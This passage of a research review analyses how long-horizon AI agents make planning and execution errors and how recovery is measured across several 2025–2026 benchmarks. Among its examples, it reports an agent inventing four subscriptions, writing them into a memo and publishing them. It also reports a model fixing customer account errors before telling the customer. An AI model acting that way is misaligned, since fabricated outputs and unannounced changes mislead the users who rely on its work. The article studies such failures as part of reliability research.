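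To learn which error comes first when an agent has to both plan and act, researchers have to examine ordinary runs, because experiments with a supplied plan can't show this. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies 2,518 runs in software engineering, terminal use and bioinformatics. Human annotators found the first mistake in each run that had one. They counted a decision as a mistake if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from any path to a solution.

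A language model then sorted the mistakes into ten families. Reasoning and planning errors were the most common first mistakes, while action errors were the most common overall:

| Type of mistake | Share of first mistakes | Share of all mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and planning | 46% | 35% |
| Action | 24% | 45% |
| Everything else | 30% | 20% |

The figures differ because one bad decision can produce many bad actions. Suppose a coding agent wrongly concludes that a bug is in the login code and tries five edits there, and the system rejects them all. The agent wouldn't have attempted any of those edits if it had diagnosed the bug correctly. But a count of all mistakes records one reasoning error and five action errors, which suggests that the agent mainly needs to get better at editing.

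Rahman and colleagues also had the model label each mistake as a fresh fault or a consequence of an earlier one. Only 35% of action errors were fresh, compared with 46% of planning errors and 69% of reasoning errors. If we multiply each family's share of mistakes by the proportion that were fresh, we get an estimate of about 41% of fresh faults for reasoning and planning together and about 35% for action. That gap is much narrower than the one among first mistakes.

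Counting every mistake also gives more weight to runs in which the agent keeps making mistakes. Terminal runs with at least one mistake had 7.5 wrong steps on average, compared with 2.8 in software engineering. Terminal runs made up 76% of the flawed runs in these two domains but contained 89% of the wrong steps. The overall count therefore mostly describes what agents do in a terminal after their first mistake.

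Once an agent had made one mistake, another often followed immediately. In software engineering, 40.4% of steps were wrong after a wrong step, compared with 3.0% after a correct one. In terminal use, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%. This doesn't prove that the first error caused the next, because difficult tasks and weak agents produce more errors throughout. The planted errors in Sinha and colleagues' experiment are better evidence of causation, though only for models doing sums without deliberating. Real runs also have a more direct mechanism, since an agent that acts on a false belief will often keep making mistakes until it drops the belief.

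Reasoning and planning errors are the most common first mistakes, but they come first in only 46% of the flawed runs. About 30% of the flawed runs still succeeded, so a first mistake doesn't always cause a failure. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding errors that the agent later undid from their root-cause labels. The comparison leaves out about 43% of the failed runs, in which the annotators found no single decisive mistake because the failure built up gradually.

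The families also don't exactly match plan and execution errors. The action family includes choosing an unsuitable tool and repeating a failed command unchanged, both of which can be plan errors. This suggests that execution errors start fewer than 24% of flawed runs, unless many of the mistakes in the smaller families are execution errors. The family labels from two judging models agreed only moderately well, with a kappa of 0.66, so small differences between families don't mean much, but the gap between 46% and 24% is large enough to take seriously.

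### Whether the mix changes on longer tasks

A longer task gives an agent more actions to get wrong, but also requires a longer plan and more memory. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) introduced the HORIZON benchmark to study how failures change with task length. They extended tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks into one, and collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

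As tasks were extended, success typically stayed fairly stable or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. This drop came after very few extensions for web agents and later for agents working with operating systems and databases.

Wang and colleagues report that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks grow. In one planning failure, a database agent deleted a backup before the data transfer had finished. In one memory failure, a shopping agent filtered for new products but added a renewed one to the cart many pages later.

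This is weak evidence that plan errors overtake execution errors on long tasks. None of HORIZON's seven failure categories is specifically for a sound step carried out badly. Its planning category covers wrong actions as well as wrong subplans, and an agent that keeps repeating a failed click is counted under accumulated errors. The shopping agent's failure is arguably an execution error too, because the agent had the right constraint but failed to apply it, which James Reason would call a lapse. A language model assigned the labels and agreed well with a human annotator, but the researchers checked this on only 40 failed runs.

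Rahman and colleagues found a steadier mix of error types within individual runs. They divided each failed run into thirds and found that action errors made up 41% of mistakes in the first third, 48% in the second and 45% in the last. Reasoning and planning errors made up 39%, 34% and 33%. Problems with tools and setup fell from 14% to about 3%, while errors in checking the work or deciding when to stop appeared mainly near the end. The clearest change was that the share of new errors, as opposed to consequences of earlier ones, fell from 58% in the first third to 39% in the last.

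### How errors compound

A small chance of error at each step can add up to a large chance of failure. In the simplest version of the formula for Sokoban, any error ruins the task, so an agent that gets each step right with independent probability $p$ completes $T$ steps with probability $p^T$. At 99% reliability over 100 steps,

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

so an agent that is almost always right at each step fails nearly two times out of three.

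Sinha and colleagues turn this formula around to find the number of steps an agent can complete with a given chance of success $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At 99% per-step reliability, an agent has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, that rises to about 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point in reliability therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer, which is the basis for the argument that slow progress on short tests can hide rapid progress on long tasks.

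Repair fits into the same calculation. If the agent makes an error with probability $e$ at each step and repairs a share $r$ of its errors, only the unrepaired ones count against it:

$$P(\text{success}) = (1 - e(1-r))^T$$

With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the results are:

| Share of errors repaired | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Half | 61% |
| Nine in ten | 90% |

In this model, repairing half of all errors has the same effect on the success rate as making half as many, so the success rate alone doesn't distinguish an agent that is good at avoiding errors from one that is good at repairing them. The calculation also assumes that repairs take no steps, but a real agent uses steps on them and may reach its step limit.

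Treating errors at each step as independent is a reasonable approximation in some artificial tasks. *seqBench* (Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi, 2025) asked models to write out a complete route through a maze with locked doors and scattered keys. Success fell roughly exponentially with the length $L$ of the correct route, following $e^{-L/L_0}$. The constant $L_0$ was 85.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.6 for the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, or about 98.8% and 54% reliability per step. *seqBench* interprets this pattern as a sign that errors accumulate with some independence. But the models wrote each route in one go without feedback from the maze, so they couldn't try a locked door, find that it wouldn't open and go back for the key. Any departure from the correct route counted as failure.

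Agents in real environments fit the formula less well. With independent steps and a constant error rate, success falls fastest at the beginning and then levels off. But on HORIZON's tasks, success stayed fairly stable at first and then dropped sharply. Each extension of a task can add more than one step, which may exaggerate the drop, but the pattern suggests that steps become less reliable as tasks get longer.

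Errors also cluster in particular runs. In Rahman and colleagues' terminal data, 55% of runs had no mistakes. Agents made a new mistake after 5.3% of correct steps, and runs averaged 31 steps. If every step carried the same independent risk, only about 18% of 31-step runs would have no mistakes. Variation in run length explains part of the gap, but much of it probably comes from differences in task difficulty and between agents.

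When errors cluster in certain tasks, the simple formula can underestimate how many tasks an agent completes. Suppose an agent is perfectly reliable on half of its 100-step tasks and 98% reliable per step on the other half. Its average per-step reliability is still 99%, but it completes about 57% of the tasks instead of the 37% the formula gives. Repairs are likely to be uneven too. If agents repair most of their errors on easy tasks and few on hard ones, an overall repair rate of one half won't produce the 61% in the table.

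The timing of a repair also matters because one error often leads to another. The formula treats each error as a separate event, but in the terminal runs, 58.1% of wrong steps led directly to another wrong step. If that rate stays constant throughout a streak of wrong steps, the streak lasts about 2.4 steps on average. An agent that corrects its first wrong step immediately would therefore avoid up to 1.4 further wrong steps on average and have less to undo.

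## How recovery is defined and measured

Researchers' rules for what counts as repairing an error differ widely. An agent might notice a mistake without fixing it, fix it without finishing the task, or finish the task with the mistake still in place. Published recovery rates range from under 2% to over 90%, partly because researchers count different things.

### From noticing an error to finishing the task

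Recovery has up to four stages: the agent detects that something is wrong, localizes the step that caused it, repairs the effects, and completes the task. In the Delta example, the agent typed "SEA" into the address bar, detected the problem at step 5, and repaired it at step 8. Before the repair, it had to work out that the click was at fault rather than the airport code. After the repair, it still had to find the flight.

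Duan and colleagues count an error as detected at the first step where the agent acknowledges it or does something clearly aimed at fixing it. Of the 725 repairs they recorded, 172 had no such step. For example, an agent might keep switching between two product pages, although it already knows that only one product fits the budget, and then simply buy that one. The loop is over, but nothing in the trajectory shows that the agent noticed it.

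Localization is harder to observe, so researchers infer it from the effect of hints. Hu and colleagues restart agents after an error and give them no hint, a notice that something went wrong, or the location of the error. If the notice helps, the agent had trouble detecting the error, and if the location helps further, it also had trouble localizing it. This inference only works when the agent could have done the task without the error, but 83% of their test cases came from models that complete 5% to 18% of the tasks from a clean start.

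*Lost in Recovery* (2026) counts a state as repaired if the same later actions would have the same results from it as from the intended state. An agent can therefore leave an extra entry in the browser's history but must correct a wrong date in a booking form. *LiveClawBench* (2026) uses a much looser measure called recovery quality, the share of post-error calls in which the agent changed the arguments or switched tools. The new call doesn't have to work, so an agent that tried five wrong airport codes in a row would get a perfect score.

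### The recovery rate

The simplest recovery rate is the share of errors that the agent repairs. If $R$ is the number of repaired errors and $N$ the number of unrepaired ones, the rate is

$$\rho = \frac{R}{R+N}$$

Suppose an agent makes ten errors over four runs of a flight-booking task. In run C, it signs up for a newsletter and changes the site's language by mistake, but neither error affects the booking.

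| Run | Errors | Repaired | Repaired within five steps | Booked the right flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| D | 6 | 5 | 5 | No |

These four runs support at least five different recovery rates:

| Definition | Rate |
|---|---|
| Errors repaired by the end of the run | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Errors repaired within five steps | 6 of 10 (60%) |
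| Errors repaired in a run that also booked the right flight | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Runs in which the agent repaired every error | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Runs with an error that booked the right flight | 3 of 4 (75%) |

The recovery rate also depends on what counts as one error. If the agent in run D made the same wrong click six times and fixed the first five, Duan and colleagues would count six errors, because they treat a recurrence after a repair as a new error. A researcher who counted the six clicks as one unrepaired error would get an overall rate of 2 in 5, or 40%.

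The choice of denominator also matters in real data. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran agents on each task twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault. The fault was a lost confirmation, such as a timeout instead of a receipt after a payment had gone through. Agents recovered in 1,124 of the 2,880 runs with the fault (39.0%). In 474 of the pairs, however, the agent had also failed the normal run, so it may not have been able to do the task at all. Excluding those pairs leaves the number of recoveries unchanged but raises the recovery rate to 46.7%.

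The test environment can also end a run before the agent has a chance to recover. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), agents completed the task after 3.3% to 25.9% of the malformed tool calls that hardware faults caused. The recovery rate was 0% for faults that produced a flood of text with no valid action, but the environment ended the run at that point, so this rate doesn't measure the agents' ability to recover.

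### Annotating natural errors

One way to study recovery is to let agents work normally and mark their errors and repairs afterwards. Duan and colleagues built their dataset, ReInBench, this way in October 2026. It contains 986 runs of desktop agents and 273 runs of a web agent. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers then checked every label. Each error has its own repair criterion, an observable state that would show the problem was gone. The agent could reach that state by undoing the error or by finding another valid route.

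The agents repaired 725 of 1,403 errors, or 51.7%. The median repair took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, and the slowest overall took 78. Agents that visibly noticed an error usually did so after about one step, but the time from noticing to repair varied more.

The results differed considerably by model. The last column follows from the counts of runs, errors and repairs:

| Model | Runs | Errors | Share repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
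|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 (web tasks) | 273 | 201 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

Kimi K2.5 repaired a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it made fewer errors and left slightly fewer unrepaired per run. An agent with a higher recovery rate is therefore not necessarily more reliable, because it may also make more errors. GPT-5's low recovery rate isn't comparable with the others because the model worked on different tasks and its records had no screenshots, which makes repairs harder to confirm.

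On desktop tasks where all three models made errors, the recovery rates were 43.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 52.7% for Kimi K2.5. The models tended to recover on different tasks. Of the shared tasks where at least one model repaired all its errors, all three did so on 7.8% and exactly one did so on 52.9%. Duan and colleagues also built a system, ReCoF, that predicts which errors an agent will repair.

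After repairing one error, agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type in the same run, compared with 47.5% of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked before. But an agent that has repaired one error can already fix that type, so it would likely repair later ones at a high rate even if it had learned nothing from the first repair.

Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired only some, and 20.6% when they repaired none. Partial repair may have done no better than no repair because the partly repaired runs probably involved harder tasks. A run needs at least two errors to count as partly repaired, but only one to count as unrepaired.

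Annotation shows how often agents make and repair errors in ordinary work, and how long the repairs take. It can't show what would have happened without an error. It is also a poor way to compare models, because each model makes its own errors, and a model whose errors are all hard to repair will have a low recovery rate. Annotators may miss errors that the agent never mentions, which would make the rate too high. An agent that runs out of steps just before a repair is counted as not having recovered, which lowers the rate.

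### Injecting faults

Researchers can also cause a failure deliberately to compare runs with and without it. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) does this with 830 questions about databases and a library of 4,450 functions. For example, an agent can list the employees who report to Shelley and their salaries by calling a single function. It can also look up Shelley's employee number with one function, then use that number in another to list the people who report to her. The functions have uninformative names, so the agent has to search for them and read their documentation.

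The researchers disabled whichever correct function the agent called first. An error message told the agent that the function was unavailable and that it should try another, and there was always another way to answer the question. Accuracy still fell sharply:

| Model | Accuracy without the fault | Accuracy with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |
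| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |

These are older instruct models, and current ones would probably do better. The message also identifies what went wrong and where, so the benchmark mainly tests whether the agent can find and carry out another plan. Much of the difficulty is in the search, since in 53% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When the researchers gave Qwen 2.5 only the three functions relevant to each question, disabling one of them reduced its accuracy only slightly.

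Injection is the best of the three designs for showing that a particular fault caused a failure, provided there are clean runs to compare with. In UndoBench, agents renewed a customer's service contract in all 80 clean runs, so they could do the task, but they never recovered after a lost confirmation. However, their software retried failed calls automatically, so the result reflects the whole system more than the model's judgment. An agent can recover only from a fault that occurs, so *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) includes clean runs as a baseline but excludes injection runs in which the fault never occurred.

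An injected fault usually differs from an agent's own mistake. The agent in *Hell or High Water* had a sound plan and got an explicit error message, whereas an agent that searches for the wrong Friday gets a normal page of flights. Models may also be worse at correcting their own errors than those of others. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested models on errors in their own output and on the same kinds of error from an outside source. It estimates that models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors that they had the knowledge to catch, and that Claude Sonnet 4 missed 41.4%. These errors were in written answers, but if models handle errors in their actions the same way, tests with external faults will overestimate how well agents repair their own mistakes.

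### Restarting agents from a shared checkpoint

Researchers can compare agents on the same natural error, meaning one that an agent made in ordinary work. They restore the environment to a checkpoint just after the error and let other agents continue from there.

In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 1,216 desktop test cases this way. The new agent takes over immediately after the root-cause error or after one, three or five further steps. They measured both whether it recognized the error on taking over and whether it completed the task. GPT-5.1 recognized 33.9% of the errors and, when it took over immediately, completed 23.4% of the tasks. Paired with Jedi-7B, a model that locates items on the screen, it recognized about the same share of errors, 34.6%, but completed 55.8% of the tasks. Jedi-7B probably improved the agent's clicking, not its ability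 to notice mistakes. When the same pair took over after five further steps, it completed only 29.1%.

In *SecondChance* (November 2026), Dokme, Avsian and Heck applied this design to tool-calling agents. They selected 129 errors that ten open-weight models made in three environments: a telecom and banking help desk with a simulated customer, a set of function-calling tasks, and AppWorld, which simulates personal apps. Most of the errors are silent. For example, an agent that turns on roaming for the wrong phone line gets a message that the change succeeded.

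Twelve models continued from these checkpoints with four levels of help, for a total of 5,760 runs:

- Unaided: the agent sees only the history.
- Notified: it also learns that an earlier action was a mistake.
- Localized: it also learns which action.
- Plan-assisted: it also learns what the action changed, how to undo it if there is a known way, and when to involve the customer.

To recover completely, an agent has to correct the error, avoid damaging other data and finish the task. At the help desk, it also has to meet the customer's goal, follow company policy, tell the customer about the error and make no false claims. These are the results for five of the models and for all twelve together:

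| Model | Corrected, unaided | Complete recovery, unaided | Corrected, with plan | Complete recovery, with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 21% | 16% | 43% | 27% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3% | 3% | 16% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2% | 1% | 12% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% | 19% | 5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1% | 1% | 14% | 3% |
| All twelve models | 2% | 2% | 11% | 5% |

The notice and the location made little difference to most models. In 1,437 runs at each level, agents corrected the error 28 times unaided, 33 times with a notice, 33 times with the location and 151 times with a plan. GPT-6.1-sol was an exception at the help desk, where its correction rate rose at each level, from 24% to 29%, 37% and 42%.

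These rates are low partly because the denominator includes errors with no known fix. Before testing any agent, Dokme and colleagues established that 57 of the 129 errors could be corrected and 15 could not, and left the other 57 as unknown. With a plan, GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely at 20 of the 75 checkpoints it attempted (27%). All 20 were among the 37 checkpoints with a known fix, so its rate on those was 54%. The models also had little opportunity to deliberate, because the researchers ran GPT-6.1-sol at low reasoning effort and turned reasoning off for GPT-5.4-mini and several of the open-weight models.

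A shared checkpoint allows a fair comparison of models on the same error, and varying the level of help shows how much help each model needs. This design doesn't measure how often agents make such errors. Most agents in SecondChance continued from another model's history, and they might have found their own mistakes easier or harder to repair. Each model had only one run per checkpoint and level of help, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

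### Why correcting an error is not the same as recovering

An agent can complete a task without correcting its error because the success test doesn't always check for the damage from the error. In SecondChance, 40 of the 84 successful runs in AppWorld left the original error in place, including some that left a duplicate payment.

An agent can also correct an error and still fail the task, because it still has to do the rest of the work. With a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of the 38 help-desk errors but didn't meet the customer's goal in any of those runs. To find out how much the errors themselves caused the failures, Dokme and colleagues corrected 18 function-calling errors for the agents. The agents then succeeded 44 percentage points more often than when they continued unaided, so the errors had been a major obstacle. In 20 of the 180 runs, however, the agent undid the correction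 at least once.

With a plan, agents corrected the error in 84 function-calling runs but later undid the correction in 13 of them.

A definition of recovery can also require the agent to get the customer's agreement before fixing the error. In a set of repeated help-desk runs, GPT-6.1-sol learned where the error was and made 32 complete recoveries in 54 attempts. Only 2 of the 32 met this stricter rule, because the model usually fixed the error first and told the customer afterwards. When it had a repair plan that told it to ask first, 43 of its 44 recoveries met the rule.

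Some errors can't be undone. One user asked an agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist, but the agent had no function for that and ordered a share instead. It could cancel the order but not remove it from the records. Dokme and colleagues classified the error as impossible to correct because they required the records to return to their original state, although many users would be satisfied with a cancelled order.

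### Expected recovery regret

A recovery rate leaves out the cost of recovering. On the help-desk and function-calling errors with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol with a plan used 21 model calls for each complete recovery, including the calls in its failed attempts. Llama-3.3-70B used 415. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, propose a measure called expected recovery regret (ERR), which combines failure and cost. It is the extra loss that an agent incurs compared with the best possible agent facing the same faults:

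$$\text{ERR}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{F}}\left[L(\pi, \mathcal{F}) - L(\pi^*, \mathcal{F})\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy and $\mathcal{F}$ is the process that produces the faults. The loss $L$ adds up a penalty for each step that ends in an unresolved failure and a smaller penalty for the tokens used. Each step counts $\gamma = 0.9$ times as much as the one before it.

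Nobody knows the best possible policy, so Vuddanti and Chittiprolu estimate ERR from an efficiency score, ES:

$$\text{ES} = \frac{\text{RR}}{1 + \lambda C}, \qquad \text{ERR} \approx \frac{1 - \text{ES}}{1 - \gamma}$$

RR is called the recovery rate, but it measures the share of whole runs that succeed. $C$ is the token cost of a run on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda = 0.5$ is the weight given to that cost. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time at a cost of 0.2 has an ES of 0.73 and an estimated ERR of 2.7. At a cost of 0.8, the same success rate gives an estimated ERR of 4.3.

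The estimate assumes that each step's cost has a limit, that the loss changes smoothly with the size of a fault, that the pattern of faults stays the same throughout, and that costs and outcomes vary little between runs. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu expect it to fail when a tool changes its format partway through, when retries add almost no cost, or when repairs have lasting effects on later steps.

They report that the estimates were within 5% of the measured regret for five recovery methods, but there are reasons to doubt this result. They measured regret against the best method they tested in each setting, so the best method should have zero regret, but the lowest measured value they report is 1.87. Their derivation also drops the term $\lambda C \cdot \text{ES}$ as negligible, but for the method with the lowest measured regret, that term is 0.133, compared with 0.186 for the part they keep,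 $1 - \text{ES}$.

Even if the estimate is accurate, ERR doesn't distinguish repairing errors from avoiding them, and neither does the plain success rate it is based on.

### Why the rates can't be compared

These studies use the word "recovery" for quite different results:

| Study | Source of the error | What counts as recovery | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | The agent itself | Repairing the error | All marked errors | 52% |
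| Dokme and colleagues, unaided | Usually another model | Correcting the error, finishing the task and meeting other conditions | All restarts | 2% overall, 16% for the best model |
| Bu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 with Jedi-7B | Earlier desktop agents | Completing the task | All restarts | 29% to 56%, depending on the delay |
| Sah and colleagues | Injected fault | Completing the task without duplicate effects | Faulted runs whose clean run succeeded | 47% |
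| Wang and colleagues, *Hell or High Water* | Injected fault | Giving the right answer | All questions | 23% to 41% |
| Vuddanti and Chittiprolu | Mostly injected faults | Succeeding in the whole run | All runs | 38% to 96% |

The 52% recovery rate reported by Duan and colleagues and the 2% rate in SecondChance can't be compared directly. Duan and colleagues count every error, including wrong clicks that the next screenshot reveals. In SecondChance, Dokme and colleagues selected errors that had changed something in the environment, and most of those produced no warning. They also required much more than a repair to count a recovery, and mostly tested smaller models with little or no deliberation.

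Recalculating the rates with a common denominator would remove only some of these differences. Sah and colleagues publish enough counts for readers to convert their 47% into 39%, but the studies would still involve different kinds of errors, such as a wrong click or a silent change to a customer's account. Comparisons are safer between models that faced the same errors in the same study, though even then the ranking can depend on the measure. On the function-calling tasks in SecondChance, with a plan, GPT-6.1-sol corrected more errors than Gemma-4-31B (43% against 30%) but made fewer complete recoveries (19% against 24%).

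## Recovery rates for plan errors and execution errors

Agents recover from execution errors more often than from plan errors in most settings where researchers have compared the two. The clearest figures come from desktop tasks, where agents given a second chance immediately after an error recovered from more than a quarter of their execution errors and none of their plan errors. Tests of tool use mostly show the same pattern, but in one set of video games agents recovered from most errors of both kinds.

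### Second chances on desktop tasks

Hu and colleagues built the benchmark OS-RecoveryEval from the 619 failed desktop runs whose causes they labelled. The tasks take place on a simulated office worker's computer with up to 17 applications, including a banking app, a calendar and a professional network. The failed runs averaged about 60 steps, and about two-thirds involved more than one application.

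For each failure, annotators found the root-cause error and removed any unrelated earlier mistakes from the record. The researchers then replayed the run up to the error, or up to 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps past it, and let the same agent continue from there. This gave them 2,250 restart states. Many failures have fewer than six restart states because the run ended too soon or the agent had already recognized the error by that step. Each agent continued from each of its states three times, once with no help, once with a notice of the error, and once with a location hint that gave the number of the faulty step, the application and the type of error.

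An agent recovered only if it met every criterion for the task, so fixing the error and then failing at something else earned nothing.

Three of the six agents, GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3, completed 67% to 85% of the tasks from a clean start. The other three, EvoCUA-32B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and OpenCUA-72B, completed 5% to 18%. These weaker agents produced 482 of the 619 failures, so any overall average mostly reflects their results.

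### Recovery at the moment of the error

Without help, agents that restarted immediately after the error recovered in 48 of the 619 cases. Of those 48, 33 were recoveries from execution errors and none were from planning errors. The notice raised the total to 63, and 13 of the 15 extra recoveries were from perception errors, where the agent had misread the screen or its own progress. Adding the location raised the total to 86, and 19 of the 23 extra recoveries were from planning errors.

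Hu and colleagues don't report recovery rates for each type of error, but their counts and percentages are enough to estimate them:

| Root cause | Failures | Recovered without help | Recovered with the location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 118 | 33 (28%) | 33 (28%) |
| Perception | about 223 | 13 to 15 (6–7%) | 30 to 32 (13–14%) |
| Planning | about 131 | 0 (0%) | 19 to 21 (15–16%) |
| Termination | about 146 | 0 to 2 (about 1% at most) | 2 (1%) |

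Some rates are ranges because the published gains leave a few recoveries unassigned. The rates are also uncertain because Hu and colleagues left out 32 failures with mixed causes when they sorted recoveries by type. No agent recovered from any of the 32, but the table's denominators include them. If all 32 were execution errors, the execution recovery rate would be 33 of 86, or 38%. If all were planning errors, the planning recovery rate with the location given would be 19% to 21%. The unaided planning rate is zero either way, although with so few cases a true rate of 2% or 3% could easily produce no recoveries.

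The mix of agents doesn't explain the gap. Execution errors made up about 10% of the strong agents' restart states and 20% of the weak agents', so they were more common among agents that rarely recovered from any error. When restarted at the moment of the error, the weak agents recovered only 16 times in total, so the strong agents must have made at least 17 of the 33 recoveries from execution errors. The strong agents had at most 37 execution errors to repair, which means they recovered from at least 46% of them, compared with 23% of all their errors.

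The benchmark probably understates how often agents repair errors in ordinary work, especially execution errors. Hu and colleagues kept a failure only if the agent had failed the task three times out of three, and they labelled only errors that the agent never undid. This excludes cases where an agent clicks the wrong icon and immediately clicks the right one. The 118 execution errors that remained were persistent ones, and agents still repaired more of them than of any other type.

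Agents recovered from 33 execution errors at every level of help. Apparently they either saw the slip for themselves or couldn't complete the task even when they knew about it. Help did make a difference for planning errors, because agents needed to know where the plan had gone wrong. But the location hint also names the type of error, which may account for some of the 19 extra recoveries from planning errors. For the agent that opened the wrong year's tax return, the hint would have named step 24, the tax program and a "scope error", which comes close to telling the agent to check the year.

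Even with this much help, agents failed to recover from about 85% of their planning errors. Many of these failures came from the weak agents, which could seldom do the tasks at all. Across all restart states, the strong agents recovered in 18% of cases without help, 24% with the notice and 37% with the location. The weak agents' recovery rate went from under 2% to under 5%.

### Delay, other applications and lost screenshots

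The longer an agent continued after an error, the less likely it was to recover:

| Steps after the error | Strong agents | Weak agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 of 137 (23%) | 16 of 482 (3%) |
| 5 | 17 of 86 (20%) | 7 of 397 (2%) |
| 10 | 11 of 66 (17%) | 5 of 335 (1%) |
| 15 | 6 of 45 (13%) | 3 of 275 (1%) |
| 20 | 3 of 30 (10%) | 2 of 217 (1%) |
| 25 | 0 of 19 (0%) | 0 of 161 (0%) |

A case drops out of the table once the agent recognizes its mistake, so the later rows contain the errors that agents found hardest to notice. Some of the decline would therefore appear even if the delay did no damage.

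However, waiting does cause damage in many of these runs, because the agent uses the mistake in later work. One task asked Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to find every recurring charge in a bank account, write a memo listing the most expensive ones, and post about them on a professional network. At step 4, the agent reached a page that listed seven automatic payments but opened none of them. At step 14, having looked only at the account's investments, it concluded that it knew the recurring charges and left the bank's pages. At step 32, it wrote a memo with four subscriptions it had made up, including Netflix and a gym membership. It saved the memo at step 54 and published the list at step 64.

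At step 14, the agent could have repaired this error by opening the payments page. By step 64, it also had to rewrite the memo and correct a public post. Editing only the post would have left the false memo in place, and the agent had to go back to the bank for the real charges before it could write a correct post.

Errors that spread across applications were generally harder to repair. Agents recovered without help in 7.0% of cases when the error and its effects stayed within one application, 4.0% when they involved two, and 2.5% when they involved three or more. These figures combine all six agents and all the delays.

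In the 1,539 states where the error had spread to another application, no agent recovered without returning to the application where the error began. Unaided agents returned in 33% of those runs, and in the rest they worked only on the later documents and messages. The notice raised the share to 39%, and the location hint raised it to 93%, as expected, since the hint names the application.

Only about one in ten of the agents that returned recovered, whatever help they had. Hu and colleagues conclude that the location hint gets agents to the right place but doesn't make the repair any easier. This may be slightly too pessimistic. Agents that go back without help have probably noticed something wrong, so their cases may be easier than those where agents go back only because of the hint. If the hint added harder cases and the recovery rate stayed the same, it may have helped with some repairs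 too.

Agents may also lose the evidence they need, because the software saves space by giving each agent only its 20 most recent screenshots. The screenshot of the error is still available after 15 steps, is about to disappear after 20, and is gone after 25. Agents made no unaided recoveries after 25 steps, and Hu and colleagues attribute much of this drop to the missing screenshot.

The numbers are too small to settle the matter. After 20 steps, agents recovered in only 5 of 247 cases. At the same rate, they would have recovered in three or four of the 180 cases after 25 steps, and in fewer if the earlier decline had continued. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to vary the number of screenshots while keeping the delay fixed. Memory can't be the only obstacle, since agents recovered from no planning errors even when they restarted immediately and could see everything. A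 version of Qwen that Hu and colleagues trained on examples of recovery also failed in every case from 20 steps on.

### Why a flawed plan is harder to repair

An execution error, like a human slip, usually shows up in the next observation. The agent's plan is still sound, and it has done little or nothing since the error, so it can often go back one step and try again.

A flawed plan often produces the screens the agent expects. The agent in the subscription task meant to leave the bank and open the word processor, and the next screens showed that it had. An agent can't find this mistake by checking each result against its plan, because the plan itself is wrong. It has to check the plan against the task or go back to evidence it skipped. Until it does, each successful step looks like progress but adds to the work it will later have to undo.

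Hu and colleagues give much the same explanation. They report that errors other than execution errors stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps, and that 60% of these errors showed only at the final step. They give no such figures for execution errors because they treat those as inherently visible in the next screenshot.

Their own counts suggest that agents don't always notice execution errors at once. If they did, such errors would be rare among the later restart states, because a case drops out after the agent recognizes its mistake. But execution errors make up about 18% of the states from five steps onwards, close to their 19% share at the moment of the error. The weak agents account for most of these. For example, Qwen typed its draft into Firefox's search bar a second time even though the evidence of the first error was on the screen.

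Under this explanation, recovery depends on the evidence an agent has of an error, and agents differ in how well they use it. Other studies could test this by checking whether execution errors and tool faults that give no sign of failure are hard to recover from, even when the agent's plan was sound. Plan errors that cause visible failures should also be easier to repair than those that seem to work.

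### Silent failures in tool use

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PlanBench-XL*, tested the first prediction with 327 questions about a simulated retail business. The agent has access to 1,665 tools but sees only those that its searches return, and it needs at least five tool calls to find an answer. To make recovery necessary, the researchers replaced some of the tools on the route to the answer. For example, a replacement for the tool that looks up a refund's status might behave in one of these ways:

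- Explicit failure: it returns an error message, such as a statement that the service is unavailable.
- Silent failure: it returns a useless value, such as "tuna" as the status of the refund.
- Misleading substitute: it looks up something related, such as the status of the order.

The comparison used the same questions and replaced the same set of tools for each of these faults, leaving one working route to the answer. All four models tested had their lowest accuracy with silent failures. This is good evidence that a fault's visibility matters, since only the behavior of the replaced tools differed.

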